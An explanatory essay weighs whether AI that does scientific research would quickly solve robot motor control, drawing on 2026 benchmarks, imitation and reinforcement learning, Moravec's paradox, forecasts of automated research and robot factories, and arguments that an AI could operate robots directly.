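# Whether AI that does scientific research would speed up robotics and motor control

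## What the question asks and how robots are made to move

Robotics is the branch of engineering that builds machines to sense their surroundings and act on them. A large part of it is motor control, which means turning what a body senses into the forces and movements that carry out a task. Artificial intelligence (AI) has advanced much faster at work done inside a computer than at motor control. *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) describes a belief among many people in San Francisco's AI circles that robotics will soon catch up. One reason they have to think so is research AI, meaning an AI system that itself proposes ideas, writes code, runs experiments and interprets the results. If such a system could do the work of a robotics laboratory, robots might improve as fast as software does. Nobody has settled whether they would, and the funder Coefficient Giving lists sudden robotics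 progress driven by AI among the questions it wants people to study.

Two results from 2026 show the size of the gap. *Inside the AI Index* (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports that AI agents' score on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks done by typing commands to a computer, rose from 20% in 2025 to 77.3%. It also reports that the best models match or beat people on PhD-level science questions and competition mathematics. These tests measure skills used in research, but not research itself. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (25 November 2026), Artificial Analysis gave nine leading language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practised every task five times and then attempted it in ten new scenes. All nine walked the robot to its goal every time. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they got a total of five dishes into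 the rack, and none ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine.

### Three separate claims

"AI will solve robotics" can mean at least three things, and people often offer evidence for one as evidence for another.

The question can mean whether research AI would speed up robotics research. The AI would write training code, build simulators and try out new methods, and robots would get better software of whatever kind works best. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, expects a modest version of this soon. Roboticists would use GPT-6 Astra, the language model OpenAI released in September 2026, to generate simulated environments and training data.

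It can also mean that a capable AI operates robots directly, with no research in between. An OpenAI employee connected Astra to a cheap robot arm and a set of brushes and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. By the fifth attempt, Williams judged the painting "astonishingly good". *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested several language models on a range of robot bodies, including the robot dog from Anthropic's earlier Project Fetch, and in some settings let the models command the motors directly.

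It can also mean that AI designs better robot bodies, with tougher hands and stronger actuators. An actuator is the part that produces movement, which in most robots is an electric motor with gears. The evidence for this is thin. OpenAI showed a 3D model of a car transmission that Astra had made in a design program, but the 3D model doesn't show whether the gears would carry a load or last a year.

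The painting is evidence for direct operation but almost no evidence about research. Research AI could also succeed while direct operation fails. It might help roboticists write a small, fast policy (the program or neural network that maps a robot's sensor readings to its next action) even if the large model itself remains too slow to drive an arm. Williams notes that Astra pauses for seconds between movements and is far too large to run on board a robot. Better robot bodies need factories, regardless of progress in software.

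### How soon, and how many robots

"Quickly" is also vague. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* gives two forecasts from 2025. In March, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, spoke of a "few-years-away problem". In September, the roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted that the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

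Others measure progress in months. Playground calculated in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) that relative capability on its index of robot policies rose more than ninefold in the three months to November 2026, against 2.4-fold in the whole year before. Playground projects that, at this pace, the top policy would complete about 90% of the hardest tasks in a prominent test on physical robots within a year. Three months is a short period to extrapolate from, and Playground offers robot evaluation as a service, but the jump is large. At the slow end, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that electric power took 40 years to replace steam in factories, and that Waymo started testing self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years ago.

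These people could all be right, because they are talking about different events. Researchers can solve a benchmark in months while profitable use takes years and replacing most physical labour takes decades.

To get from a working laboratory robot to millions in use, engineers mostly need to make robots that can repeat tasks reliably and handle unexpected situations. Getting a robot to do a task once is much easier than getting it to do the same task hundreds of times a day for years, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. Reflex, a robot maker in Brooklyn, wants the wires in its machines to survive at least 20 million bends. Even a small failure rate adds up, since a robot that does 300 tasks a day and succeeds 99% of the time fails three times a day, and a million such robots fail three million times a day.

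Agibot, a Chinese manufacturer, ran a public trial of this kind by staffing a Shanghai convenience store with six humanoids for 24 hours. According to Asianet Newsable's *Humanoid Robots Put On 24-Hour Shift At China Convenience Store*, they completed 1,730 tasks, which is only about 12 per robot per hour, and 683 of those tasks were greetings. The cleaning robot encountered a full bin on its route, left the shop and never returned to its starting position.

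Robots built for narrow tasks already ship in the millions. Dreame shipped 1.5 million robot vacuums in a single quarter, according to The Business Times' *'My ultimate dream is a bit like The Matrix'*. The market for general-purpose robots is quite different. The research firm Counterpoint found that more than 60% of robot shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection or research, according to Hindustan Times.

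### One pin, from camera to contact

Suppose a robot arm has to pick a steel pin off a table and push it into a hole.

A camera delivers an image as a grid of numbers, in which a few dozen pixels belong to the pin. The policy takes the image and the current angles of the arm's joints and produces an action, typically the next position and rotation of the gripper. In symbols, *a* = π(*o*), where *o* is the sensor data, *a* is the action and π is the policy.

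A lower-level controller converts such an action into a target angle for each joint, compares the target with the actual angle hundreds of times a second or more, and sets the turning force (torque) of each motor roughly in proportion to the difference. *Common misconceptions about the complexity in robotics vs AI* (Tentative Thoughts, 2024), by a robotics researcher, stresses how much complexity this step hides. "Move the hand forward" feels like one instruction to a person, but the controller has to turn it into changing forces that differ for a full cup, an empty cup and a cup stuck to the table with honey.

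An error of a millimetre does no harm while the pin moves through free air, but it matters once the pin touches the rim of the hole. If the pin is 3 mm across and the hole 3.1 mm, the pin's centre can be off by only 0.05 mm. An arm that resists displacement like a spring, with a stiffness of, say, 10 newtons per millimetre, turns a one-millimetre error into a sideways push of 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water. That can tilt the pin, jam it or knock it out of the grip. A person avoids this by letting the fingers give a little and feeling for the edge.

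If the pin always lay in the same spot, an engineer could script the whole movement, and most industrial robots do work this way. Learning becomes worthwhile when the pin, the hole or the lighting varies.

The most common method is imitation learning, also called behaviour cloning. A person first operates the robot remotely (teleoperation), often through a virtual-reality headset, and inserts the pin a few hundred times while the computer records every image and action. Training then adjusts the policy until its actions are as close as possible to the person's, for example by minimising the average of (π(*o*) − *a*)² across the recordings. Imitation learning works better than some roboticists expected. Benjie Holson, who devised a set of household challenges for humanoids, thought that inserting a key would require a sense of force. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for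 humanoid robots*, he says he then visited the company Physical Intelligence and learned that its robots do it with cameras alone.

The weakness of copying is that the policy learns only from the situations in the recordings. If the demonstrator never dropped the pin, the policy has no example to follow after a drop. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for the research institute Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) found that Physical Intelligence's robot turned its key about five times more slowly than a person, with no demonstration on any other lock. The company's success rate across Holson's challenges averaged around 52%.

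Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error instead of from demonstrations, using a score called the reward. The robot might earn one point whenever the pin ends up fully seated, and training makes the actions that preceded a point more likely next time. A policy trained this way can discover for itself how to recover from mistakes and may end up better than any human operator, but it needs many attempts. At 30 seconds each, 10,000 attempts take 83 hours of robot time, which can't be sped up, and an untrained policy may take a very long time to seat a pin by luck. Engineers therefore often start from an imitation-trained policy or give partial points for getting close.

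A robot can make these attempts in a physics simulator, where training can run thousands of times faster than in the physical world. But a simulator only approximates friction, soft materials and lighting, so a policy that succeeds there may fail on a real arm. Roboticists call this loss of performance the simulation-to-reality gap. The gap is serious here because the friction of steel on steel and the exact shape of the rim determine whether the pin slides in or sticks.

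A vision-language-action model is a policy built from a language model that can already process images. Researchers at Google built the first one, RT-2, in 2023 by training such a language model further on 130,000 robot demonstrations, so that it took in a camera image and a written instruction and put out gripper positions and rotations. The training is still largely imitation, but the language model adds general knowledge, so an instruction like "put the pin in the left-hand hole" needs no new program. The largest version of RT-2 was slow, issuing only one to three commands a second, by Williams's account. People react in about a quarter of a second, and a slipping pin has to be corrected even sooner.

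In February 2026 Rivière and Denain rated robots' ability to insert small objects precisely as having "significant limits in lab", the second-lowest of their five grades. The best results they found were for plugs. One research team inserted four types of rigid connector with 100% success, taking 27 seconds for each, and the battery maker CATL claims 99% reliability at human speed for humanoids that plug flexible cables into battery packs. Playground measured no progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026, but the leading system's odds then rose 21-fold within three months. In the Artificial Analysis test, GPT-6.2 Astra fitted a part onto a moving cart in all ten of its attempts, though the contact was simulated.

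### Why walking came first

Every language model in that test got the humanoid across the room, but the models only decided where to go. A separate, ready-made controller did the hard part, which was keeping the robot balanced, as Laurente-Ticong notes in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. Results were much worse for tasks that used the hands. In every successful attempt to put a box on a shelf, the robot squeezed the box between its palms without closing its fingers.

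Commercial robotics shows the same split between locomotion (moving the body from place to place) and manipulation (handling objects). Rivière and Denain found robots delivering food in several cities and hauling goods through warehouses, while most handling and assembly tasks remained in the laboratory. They attribute this to tolerance for error, since a robot can be 10 cm off when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass. They add that navigation involves no contact forces, which is fair for wheeled robots and drones but needs qualifying for legged robots, whose feet strike the ground at every step.

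Walking is easier to train in simulation than handling objects, partly because legs always make much the same kind of contact. To simulate walking, engineers need a model of the robot's body, whose weights and lengths they know from the drawings, and a model of the ground, which a few numbers for friction, slope and bumpiness describe fairly well. During training, they can vary those numbers at random over a range wide enough to include real ground. A basic walking policy can run on joint angles and a tilt sensor, so the simulator need not produce realistic images. The reward is also easy to write (keep to the requested speed, stay upright), and it arrives at every time step. In handling, each object has its own shape, weight and friction, and the fingers slip and roll across small patches of its surface. The policy usually needs a camera, and the reward for success comes only at the end.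 Cloth is harder still because it has no fixed shape.

Walking is not a solved problem either. Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, describes a "blind gymnast" problem, in which robots perform routines they rehearsed in simulation beautifully until an unexpected kerb or a small child gets in the way. Some handling tasks already work where the surroundings stay constant. Popular Science's *Robots are finally folding towels* reports that the French company Gobano claims 99.5% success for a robot that folded towels through an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry, at 68% of a human worker's throughput.

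The simulation-to-reality gap doesn't account for all the trouble robots have with chores, either. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* traces Stanford HAI's often-repeated figure, that robots succeed in only 12% of household tasks, to a benchmark called BEHAVIOR-1K. That benchmark runs in a simulator, so the policies failed at long household activities even when they didn't have to cope with real-world physics.

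### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. Rodney Brooks and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky made similar observations in the same decade. Moravec's paradox is now the name for this pattern, in which tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines, and vice versa.

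Moravec offered an evolutionary explanation. Animals have been sensing and moving for something like a billion years, and natural selection has refined these abilities so well that we use them without noticing. Abstract thought, which he called "the thinnest veneer of human thought", is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and it feels hard because we are still bad at it. On this account, how hard a task feels to a person is a poor guide to how much computation it takes. The account also explains that programmers got stuck because nobody can write out how the fingertips find the edge of a hole, the way a teacher can write out the rules for multiplying matrices.

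Narayanan doubts nearly all of this. He argues that no one has tested the paradox and that its examples come from a biased sample. Plenty of tasks are easy for both people and machines (tic-tac-toe) or hard for both (predicting stock prices), but AI researchers seldom discuss them because they make dull research topics. With those tasks left out, the rest will fit the paradox whether or not it is true. He also suspects that reasoning cannot be separated from the older machinery it depends on, which would make open-ended reasoning, including scientific research, harder for AI than people expected from its success at chess.

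The sampling objection seems right, so the paradox should not be treated as a law that predicts which skill machines will acquire next. The objection does less to undermine the observation that the model that played every melody correctly on a toy piano could not load a washing machine. Narayanan's best evidence is computer vision, which shows that machines can acquire a skill with a long evolutionary past. Sight is as ancient as movement and used to be a standard example of the paradox, yet machine recognition of objects improved abruptly around 2012, when researchers ran methods largely dating from the 1980s on graphics processors. However, vision researchers had millions of photographs to train their models on, and roboticists have no comparable store of recorded movement and touch.

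## The case that AI researchers would soon solve robot control

People who expect fast progress in robotics know about the missing data, and Aschenbrenner (2024) acknowledges it in *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, once had some sympathy for the idea that slow progress in robotics would limit what AI could do in the physical world. He changed his mind because he concluded that robots mostly need better machine learning, and he expects AI to do the work of millions of machine-learning researchers.

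Several other writers reason along similar lines. Their combined argument goes like this:

1. Getting robots to work well is mainly a machine-learning problem. The hardware is good enough, or soon will be.
2. Once AI can do machine-learning research, companies can run many copies of it, which would give them a workforce far larger than today's robotics field.
3. These AI researchers would find learning algorithms that need much less data.
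4. They would also build better simulators and move much of the trial and error into them.
5. Years of progress in robot control would therefore fit into months.

The last step goes further than Aschenbrenner does. He thinks automated researchers could make a decade of progress on AI algorithms in a year, but he allows "a few years of delay" for robots, to solve the learning problems, test robots in the physical world and start production. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, by the end of the 2020s, so his reasoning puts capable robots in the early 2030s.

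### Is the hardware good enough?

In about a page on robots, Aschenbrenner calls robotics "primarily an ML algorithms problem (rather than a hardware problem)" and writes that the hardware is "well on its way to being solved". He gives little evidence for either claim. By 2024, some people who build humanoid robots agreed. They considered the hardware ready and thought research papers from the previous ten years already contained the other pieces.

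In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) see two main barriers, cost and control, and describe control as "a problem about improving algorithms and scaling AI". They write that today's general-purpose robots are about as dexterous as an extremely drunk person. But surgical robots with a human operator can be gentler and more precise than human hands, and one can peel a quail egg without damaging the membrane inside.

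This is a good way to argue because if a robot can do a job while a person drives it, its motors and joints must be adequate for that job, and it lacks only a policy. Every successful demonstration that engineers record for imitation learning is similar evidence. But the argument only covers jobs that people have managed by teleoperation, and the quail egg example comes from a paid advertisement by the robot's maker, as MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge in a footnote.

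### Millions of researchers, one supply of chips

The step about the workforce has better support. Training a large model takes so many chips that the same chips can afterwards run a great many copies of it. Aschenbrenner imagines 100 million automated researchers, compared with the few hundred people who now work on algorithms at a leading laboratory. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, similarly puts the number of automated researchers orders of magnitude above the number of leading human ones.

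*AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that forecasters published in April 2025, assumes that research speeds up much less than the research workforce grows. By September 2027 in the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of an AI researcher at about 50 times human speed, which provides as much labour as 15 million people. Because the copies have to share a limited supply of chips for their experiments, OpenBrain's algorithms improve only about 50 times faster than before, which is still a year's worth of progress every week.

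Aschenbrenner also calls computing power the most important bottleneck, and settles on a tenfold speed-up. He argues that automated researchers could spend far longer planning each experiment, and colleagues at AI laboratories told him that avoiding bugs and pointless runs would cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. He takes seriously an objection from his friend James Bradbury. Academic machine-learning researchers number in the tens of thousands, perhaps ten times as many as the laboratories employ on such work, but the laboratories produce most of the important advances, which Bradbury attributes to academics' shortage of chips. Aschenbrenner replies that many academics work on the wrong problems and don't know what the laboratories know, and that no academic can work at 100 times human speed. The reply is reasonable, but Bradbury's point seems even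 stronger for robotics, where researchers have to share robots as well as chips.

MacAskill and Moorhouse put numbers on the general case with a standard model from growth economics:

*g* = α · *S*^λ / *A*^β

Here *g* is the growth rate of technology, *S* is research effort, *A* is the current level of technology and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, and β at 2.4, because new ideas get harder to find. With human research effort growing at about 4% a year, technology improves by 1.25% a year (0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4).

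To make technology improve ten times faster, research effort first has to jump 21.5-fold, since 21.5 to the power 0.75 is about 10. It then has to grow by 40% a year to keep up that pace, which brings the total increase over a decade to roughly 600-fold. In one cautious projection, AI research effort grows ten million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers, which looks like easily enough for a century of technological progress in ten years.

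Research also takes laboratories, equipment and manual work, so they give thinking a weight of 0.7, roughly labour's share of research spending, and physical inputs a weight of 0.3. This raises the required increase in thinking to about 10,000-fold, which is still well below the increase they expect AI to provide.

They don't estimate separate weights for robotics, and the answer is sensitive to them. If physical inputs had a weight of 0.7 in robotics and the stock of robots and laboratories stayed fixed, a tenfold speed-up would, by the same equations, require an increase in thinking of more than 100 million-fold. The cautious projection falls short of that, but their most aggressive one (a hundred trillion-fold) would be enough. The model also favours a speed-up by assuming that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of robots.

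### Learning from fewer attempts

If AI researchers could make learning much more efficient, the lack of robot data would matter less. Forethought collected estimates of how quickly learning has become more efficient. The computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard has halved about every eight months. The closest comparison to robot learning is a study of reinforcement learning on Atari games, in which the amount of play needed to reach a given level halved every 10 to 18 months.

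If research AI achieved ten such halvings for robots, the 10,000 attempts at inserting a pin would fall to about ten, or five minutes of robot time. A laboratory with one arm could then test several ideas in an afternoon.

People are usually cited as proof that learning can be much more efficient than it is in machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, very roughly, that language models use 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain does by adulthood. In *AI 2027*, the copies of the AI researcher reduce that to about 4,000 times. But these figures compare computation, and a robot that needs less computation doesn't necessarily need fewer attempts. Babies also start with whatever evolution has built in, which could be a great deal if Moravec was right about how long ago human motor skills evolved. Atari is also an easier test than robot control, because a game restarts instantly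 and always works the same way.

Training robots in simulation is the other way to get around the shortage. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent AI to do as much of its research in simulation as it can, and MacAskill and Moorhouse list robotics among the fields where good simulations could often replace physical experiments. Research AI could plausibly help with the simulators by writing thousands of practice scenes, as Williams expects GPT-6 Astra to do, or by adjusting the simulated friction between a pin and a hole until the pin jams as often as it does with a real arm. That adjustment would still require measurements from the real arm.

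### Does progress on language models carry over?

The weakest part of this case is applying its growth figures to robots, because nearly all of them describe language models, games or the economy as a whole.

Progress might carry over to robotics in two ways. A language model's knowledge might be useful inside a robot, as it is in vision-language-action models. Or an AI that is good at improving language models might be equally good at improving robot policies, even those that contain no language model. The argument from research labour depends on the second possibility, and success at one kind of research doesn't guarantee success at another. Across algorithms in general, Forethought found that about a quarter of the families had doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average, while close to half had barely improved over several decades.

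Forethought itself expects AI to automate thinking before physical work. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that the group describes as rough, argues that thinking tasks are less varied, leave more records to learn from and avoid the complications of the physical world. Forethought guesses that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, compared with a year or less for AI algorithms.

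To address the data problem, Aschenbrenner says, roboticists can start from a model that already understands images and text, then add synthetic data, simulation and clever reinforcement learning. If that hasn't worked by the time AI can do research, he thinks it "very likely" that hundreds of millions of AI researchers will work out the rest. He also cites the poor record of people who doubted deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI. In 2021 the best models solved about 5% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, and forecasters expected slow progress. Within a year, models were solving 50%.

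That record is a reason to be careful about declaring robot control out of reach. But in most of Aschenbrenner's examples, as in maths, a computer can check an answer instantly at almost no cost. His answer to the shortage of chips also depends on cheap tests. AI researchers can try an idea on a small model and use scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training, to predict how a large one will do. A robotics researcher has the same advantage only when a cheap test, such as a simulation, predicts what happens on a physical arm.

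Some humanoid engineers have a more practical reason to expect progress in AI to carry over to robotics. They see the same problems in both fields: storing and searching huge logs, detecting when a model can't handle a situation, predicting the results of an action and learning from experience. If so, they argue, general AI with a body should arrive at about the same time as general AI without one. So far there has been a wide gap between the two, as the dishwasher results show. But computer vision eventually began to improve rapidly, and Playground's ninefold jump in three months shows that robot policies can too. Progress probably carries over to the parts of robotics that a computer can score automatically, such as training code and simulated walking. The case is much weaker for contact-heavy handling, which has to be scored on real objects.

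### From one good robot to millions

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten, *AI 2027* co-author Scott Alexander distinguishes bottlenecks that slow AI progress, such as a shortage of computing power, from those that slow the automation of the economy, such as regulation and the time it takes to build a factory. Even a perfect robot control policy would run into the second kind.

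Forethought's note is largely about this stage. "Industrial explosion" is its term for a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories, a process it divides into three stages.

| Stage | Who or what does the physical work | Forethought's estimate of growth |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | People, with AI giving instructions | A one-off rise in physical output of about tenfold |
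| Fully autonomous robot factories | Robots and other machines | The number of robots doubles in about a year at first, then faster |
| Nanotechnology | Very small machines | Doubling in days or weeks at the very fastest |

The first stage needs no new robots. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch and advise them in real time. Forethought estimates that this would roughly double each worker's output, that better management would triple the output of firms, and that office workers moving into manual jobs would double output again. Multiplied together, these gains would increase output about 12 times, which Forethought rounds down to ten.

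Forethought estimates in two ways how long the stock of robots would take to double for the first time. The first starts from American manufacturing, which each year produces goods worth about half the value of its buildings and machines. If all those goods were new factories and machines, the stock would double in about two years, and better management by AI might cut that to one. The second considers a humanoid that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year because it works day and night. It would pay for itself in five months, but Forethought lengthens this to about a year to allow time for building factories. The main text therefore gives a first doubling time of about a year, while the appendix concludes more cautiously that it would take "a few years". For comparison, the world's stock of robots last took six years to double.

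Growth then speeds up as robots get cheaper to make. Forethought estimates that the number of robots would have to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. If it took three doublings, and each of the first three took a year, there would be 8 times as many robots after three years, 64 times as many after four and a half, and 512 times as many after five and a quarter. The upper limit on growth, a doubling time of days or weeks, is based on biology, where fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks.

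These doubling times describe how fast capable robots could multiply. Forethought assumes that AI can already control a robot as well as people control their own bodies, which is what the argument from research labour is meant to establish. So a doubling time of one year is no evidence that AI would solve robot control in a year. Production does affect capability in one way, since more robots at work would record more training data.

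*AI 2027* gives the earliest dates, with superintelligence arriving around the end of 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* dates the automation of most of the economy to about 2029. Factories make a million robots a month by mid-2028, including specialised factory equipment, according to Knowt's *AI 2027*, a set of study notes on the scenario. The model for this is wartime industry in the United States, which went from making no bombers to making one an hour within three years, according to TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario could superintelligence arrive by 2027 and what happens next* (2025). OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional AI company, could do something similar by buying a carmaker such as Ford for $40 billion.

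Denain and Rivière, two researchers at Epoch AI, estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026) that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. They then consider how much factories and suppliers could produce if robots suddenly became useful enough at the end of 2027 for demand to be almost unlimited. They think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible, but that more than 15 million would take unusual luck.

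New factories take six to nine months to build in China at best, and usually two years or more elsewhere. The parts in shortest supply are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into a slow, strong one. If every suitable reducer made today went into humanoids, there would be enough for about 500,000 a year.

A million robots a month is 12 million a year, so *AI 2027* exceeds Epoch's plausible range two and a half years early, though its count includes machines that aren't humanoids. Denain and Rivière also leave out superintelligent managers and robots that build robots, which the scenario depends on. Their estimate shows how much those two factors would have to add, but it doesn't rule the scenario out. Aschenbrenner's few years of delay is much easier to reconcile with the factory figures.

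Others think decades more likely. In the Asterisk debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a participant named Lee gives AI less than a 10% chance of managing without human labour within 20 years, and his median is 50 years. He has written about self-driving cars and pavement delivery robots, and in his experience physical technology always takes longer than people expect, because it needs a lot of capital and runs into practical barriers. People did all the research in his examples, so they can't show how much faster AI researchers would go. They are better evidence about the capital needs and practical barriers, which would remain after the research was finished.

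## The case that a capable AI could operate existing robots itself

Aschenbrenner's automated researchers would look for better ways to train robots. A capable enough AI might instead operate an existing robot itself, as a human teleoperator does.

Inference Magazine's essay *And then we get the robots* argues that progress in robotics takes more than intelligence. It describes AI doing robotics research and developing algorithms and simulators that people still have to check on expensive real robots. A reader objected in the comments that the AI could pilot the robots itself, since people get good at driving an unfamiliar teleoperated robot "after hours not years of practice". The reader added that if an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI rapidly improves AI) didn't produce an AI better at this than people, it wasn't a true intelligence explosion. On this view, robotics becomes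 no harder than teleoperated robotics, and solving robot control doesn't require a separate research programme.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, similarly argues that the price of an autonomous robot overstates what the machine costs to make, because robotics companies spend heavily on algorithms and have to recover the money from a small number of sales. He suggests looking at the prices of teleoperated robots instead. A participant in the forum discussion *Are robotics bottlenecked on hardware or software* also uses teleoperated robots for comparison, and concludes that robots would become widespread if software were cheap to run and could control them as well as a human operator with the same sensors and hours of practice.

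The reader's argument is partly true by definition, because it counts an AI as the product of an intelligence explosion only if the AI can learn to operate a robot as readily as a person can. It doesn't establish when such an AI will exist. An AI could be excellent at writing training code, and greatly speed up AI research, while still misjudging where a gripper is in relation to a cup.

Human operators also bring years of other practice to their hours of training on the robot. A new operator has been picking up cups since infancy and only has to learn how the controls move the arm. Byrnes accepts a similar point about cars, agreeing that it is "apples-and-oranges" to compare a teenager's 30 hours behind the wheel with Waymo's enormous training data, because the teenager also has life experience. An AI would need a substitute for that experience, perhaps from video or simulation, or a much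 better way of learning.

### A threshold that robotics trends would miss

So far, better language models have done little for robots. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (August 2026) says this is because robotics laboratories mostly train their own models on their own data, so their work is only weakly tied to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones.

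They do build on language models that can process images, but they choose small ones. Physical Intelligence used an open model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) for its policy π0, and the humanoid company Figure used one with 7 billion. Once a model can identify the right cup and understand the instruction, a more capable one doesn't make the arm move any better. Epoch AI's *Compute for robotic manipulation* is consistent with this. The largest manipulation models typically train on about 1% of the computing power used for frontier models in other fields, and Epoch doesn't think a shortage of computing power is what holds them back.

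According to the think tank's article, this weak link may not last. Above some threshold of ability, a frontier model might control robots itself, or improve their training so much that laboratories could stop collecting demonstrations. For example, it might build far more realistic simulators, or work out from ordinary videos which movements a robot should make. Forecasts based on the present method would then underestimate the pace of progress. Suppose researchers found that every tenfold increase in demonstrations halved a robot's failure rate. They could calculate how many years of teleoperation would bring failures down to 1%, but the calculation would be useless if a model came out that needed no demonstrations. Robotics has no standard scaling laws of this kind yet, so the warning applies to any that appear later.

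ameliakmichael, who wrote the article, considers it a "very real possibility" that good robots will need data that people can only gather slowly, through work like teleoperation. Coding agents (language models that write, run and correct programs with little help) had not dramatically sped up robotics by August, which may be evidence for this. The ordinary method might also reach human level first and make the question irrelevant. A bigger weakness is that the article doesn't estimate where the threshold lies, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against its argument.

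Three weeks later, Phillip Isola of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued in *Robot-Use Agents* (2026) that three limitations of language models are "starting to melt away" with models like Claude Fable and GPT-6 Astra. Researchers used to think language models reacted too slowly, had too little sense of space and understood cause and effect too poorly to control robots.

Isola compares the AI to a puppeteer: a general model in the cloud could operate any connected robot whose makers gave it access to the sensors and motors, perhaps after a software update. Most robots today instead run a model on board that engineers have customised for that type of machine, so each new type takes a lot of work. He says that robots operated by a general model still perform far worse than specialised systems. He predicts that mediocre intelligence would quickly reach a great many machines without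 new factories, though the same connection could let hackers in.

### What human drivers have managed

How much an AI could do by operating existing robots depends on what those robots can do with a good operator. The reader who made the teleoperation argument had looked into the hardware only briefly, but remembered a video, probably more than ten years old, of a teleoperated robot cleaning a messy house, folding sheets and clearing the table. More recently, students built a teleoperated robot from about $30,000 of parts and filmed it making coffee, emptying a dishwasher, doing laundry and making a bed. The robot maker Sanctuary AI acknowledges in *AI Robotics and the Case for Teleoperation* that a person is operating the robot in most of the videos in its series "Robots Doing Stuff".

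The hardware is evidently good enough for the task shown, as with the surgical robots that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite. The videos are poor evidence about reliability or speed, because viewers don't see the failed takes and often can't tell how long the job took. Measuring how close these machines come to bare hands would require giving people the same chores with and without the robot, then counting the failures and timing the successes. Supporters of direct operation mostly offer videos, although their case depends heavily on this comparison.

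A human driver's failure is harder to interpret than a success. People drive robots with a delay on the video link, a poor sense of depth and controls that may not match the robot's arms. An AI could read every joint sensor directly, so it might succeed with the same robot where a human driver fails. People can also make up for some missing touch by looking. Benjie Holson explains in Scientific American that a camera near the robot's fingers can reveal force by showing how their rubber bends. That doesn't help with finding keys in a pocket, where the camera's view is blocked.

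Few teleoperated robots are used commercially, even though companies could hire operators in low-wage countries to do manual work anywhere in the world. This doesn't show that the hardware is incapable, because slow operation could also make the robots uneconomical. If a person operating a robot works at a third of the speed of bare hands, the company pays for three hours of labor to get one hour's worth of work, and it has to buy the robot as well. An AI operator would remove the wage, and a robot that worked around the clock at a third of human speed would do as much in a day as a person does in an eight-hour shift. If the robots are rare because they break too often, that is a more serious problem, because a better operator would only partly fix it.

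### Slow planning and fast reflexes

Even an AI with good judgement has to act quickly enough to control a robot. Berman and colleagues estimate that a model controlling a legged robot's joints in real time would need to send about 83 commands a second, or one every 12 milliseconds. Current models take 2.5 to 5 seconds per command even without reasoning, which is 200 to 400 times too slow.

To see why this matters, treat a standing robot as a weight on top of a stick of length *L*. If nothing corrects it, a small lean θ₀ grows over time *t* roughly as

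θ(*t*) = θ₀ · cosh(*t*/τ), with τ = √(*L*/*g*)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. With the weight 0.7 metres above the ankles, τ is about 0.27 seconds. A lean of one degree hardly changes in 12 milliseconds, but it reaches about 21 degrees after one second. The robot is on the floor before the model's next command arrives.

Human drivers couldn't do this either. Someone driving a humanoid chooses where it walks and what it reaches for, while an onboard controller keeps it upright. People react in about a quarter of a second, so an AI would need to be roughly 10 to 20 times faster than today's models to match them, rather than 200 to 400 times faster.

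An AI can divide the work in the same way. It sends a command that will stay valid for a while, such as "walk forward at half a metre per second". A fast controller, trained beforehand, carries out the command and keeps the robot balanced until the next one comes. But the surroundings can change in the meantime. With five seconds between commands, the robot covers 2.5 metres on old information, so in a busy corridor it would have to walk very slowly or keep stopping to look.

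The model could also write the controller as a program, which runs at full speed without the model's involvement, and then use the result to revise the code. Berman and colleagues found that several models wrote programs that kept a simulated robot dog balanced for nearly two seconds, which the researchers considered long enough to demonstrate stable balance. None of the models got a collapsed humanoid to stand up even once. Waddle Labs, a start-up, is trying to combine both options by having language-model agents write control code or call on smaller vision-language-action models.

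Delay matters less for an arm bolted to a bench, because the arm won't fall over while waiting for the model to respond. Without reasoning, a model usually took 5 to 15 seconds to respond to a camera image, so a job with 40 small movements would take between three and ten minutes. That might be acceptable for laboratory work that runs overnight.

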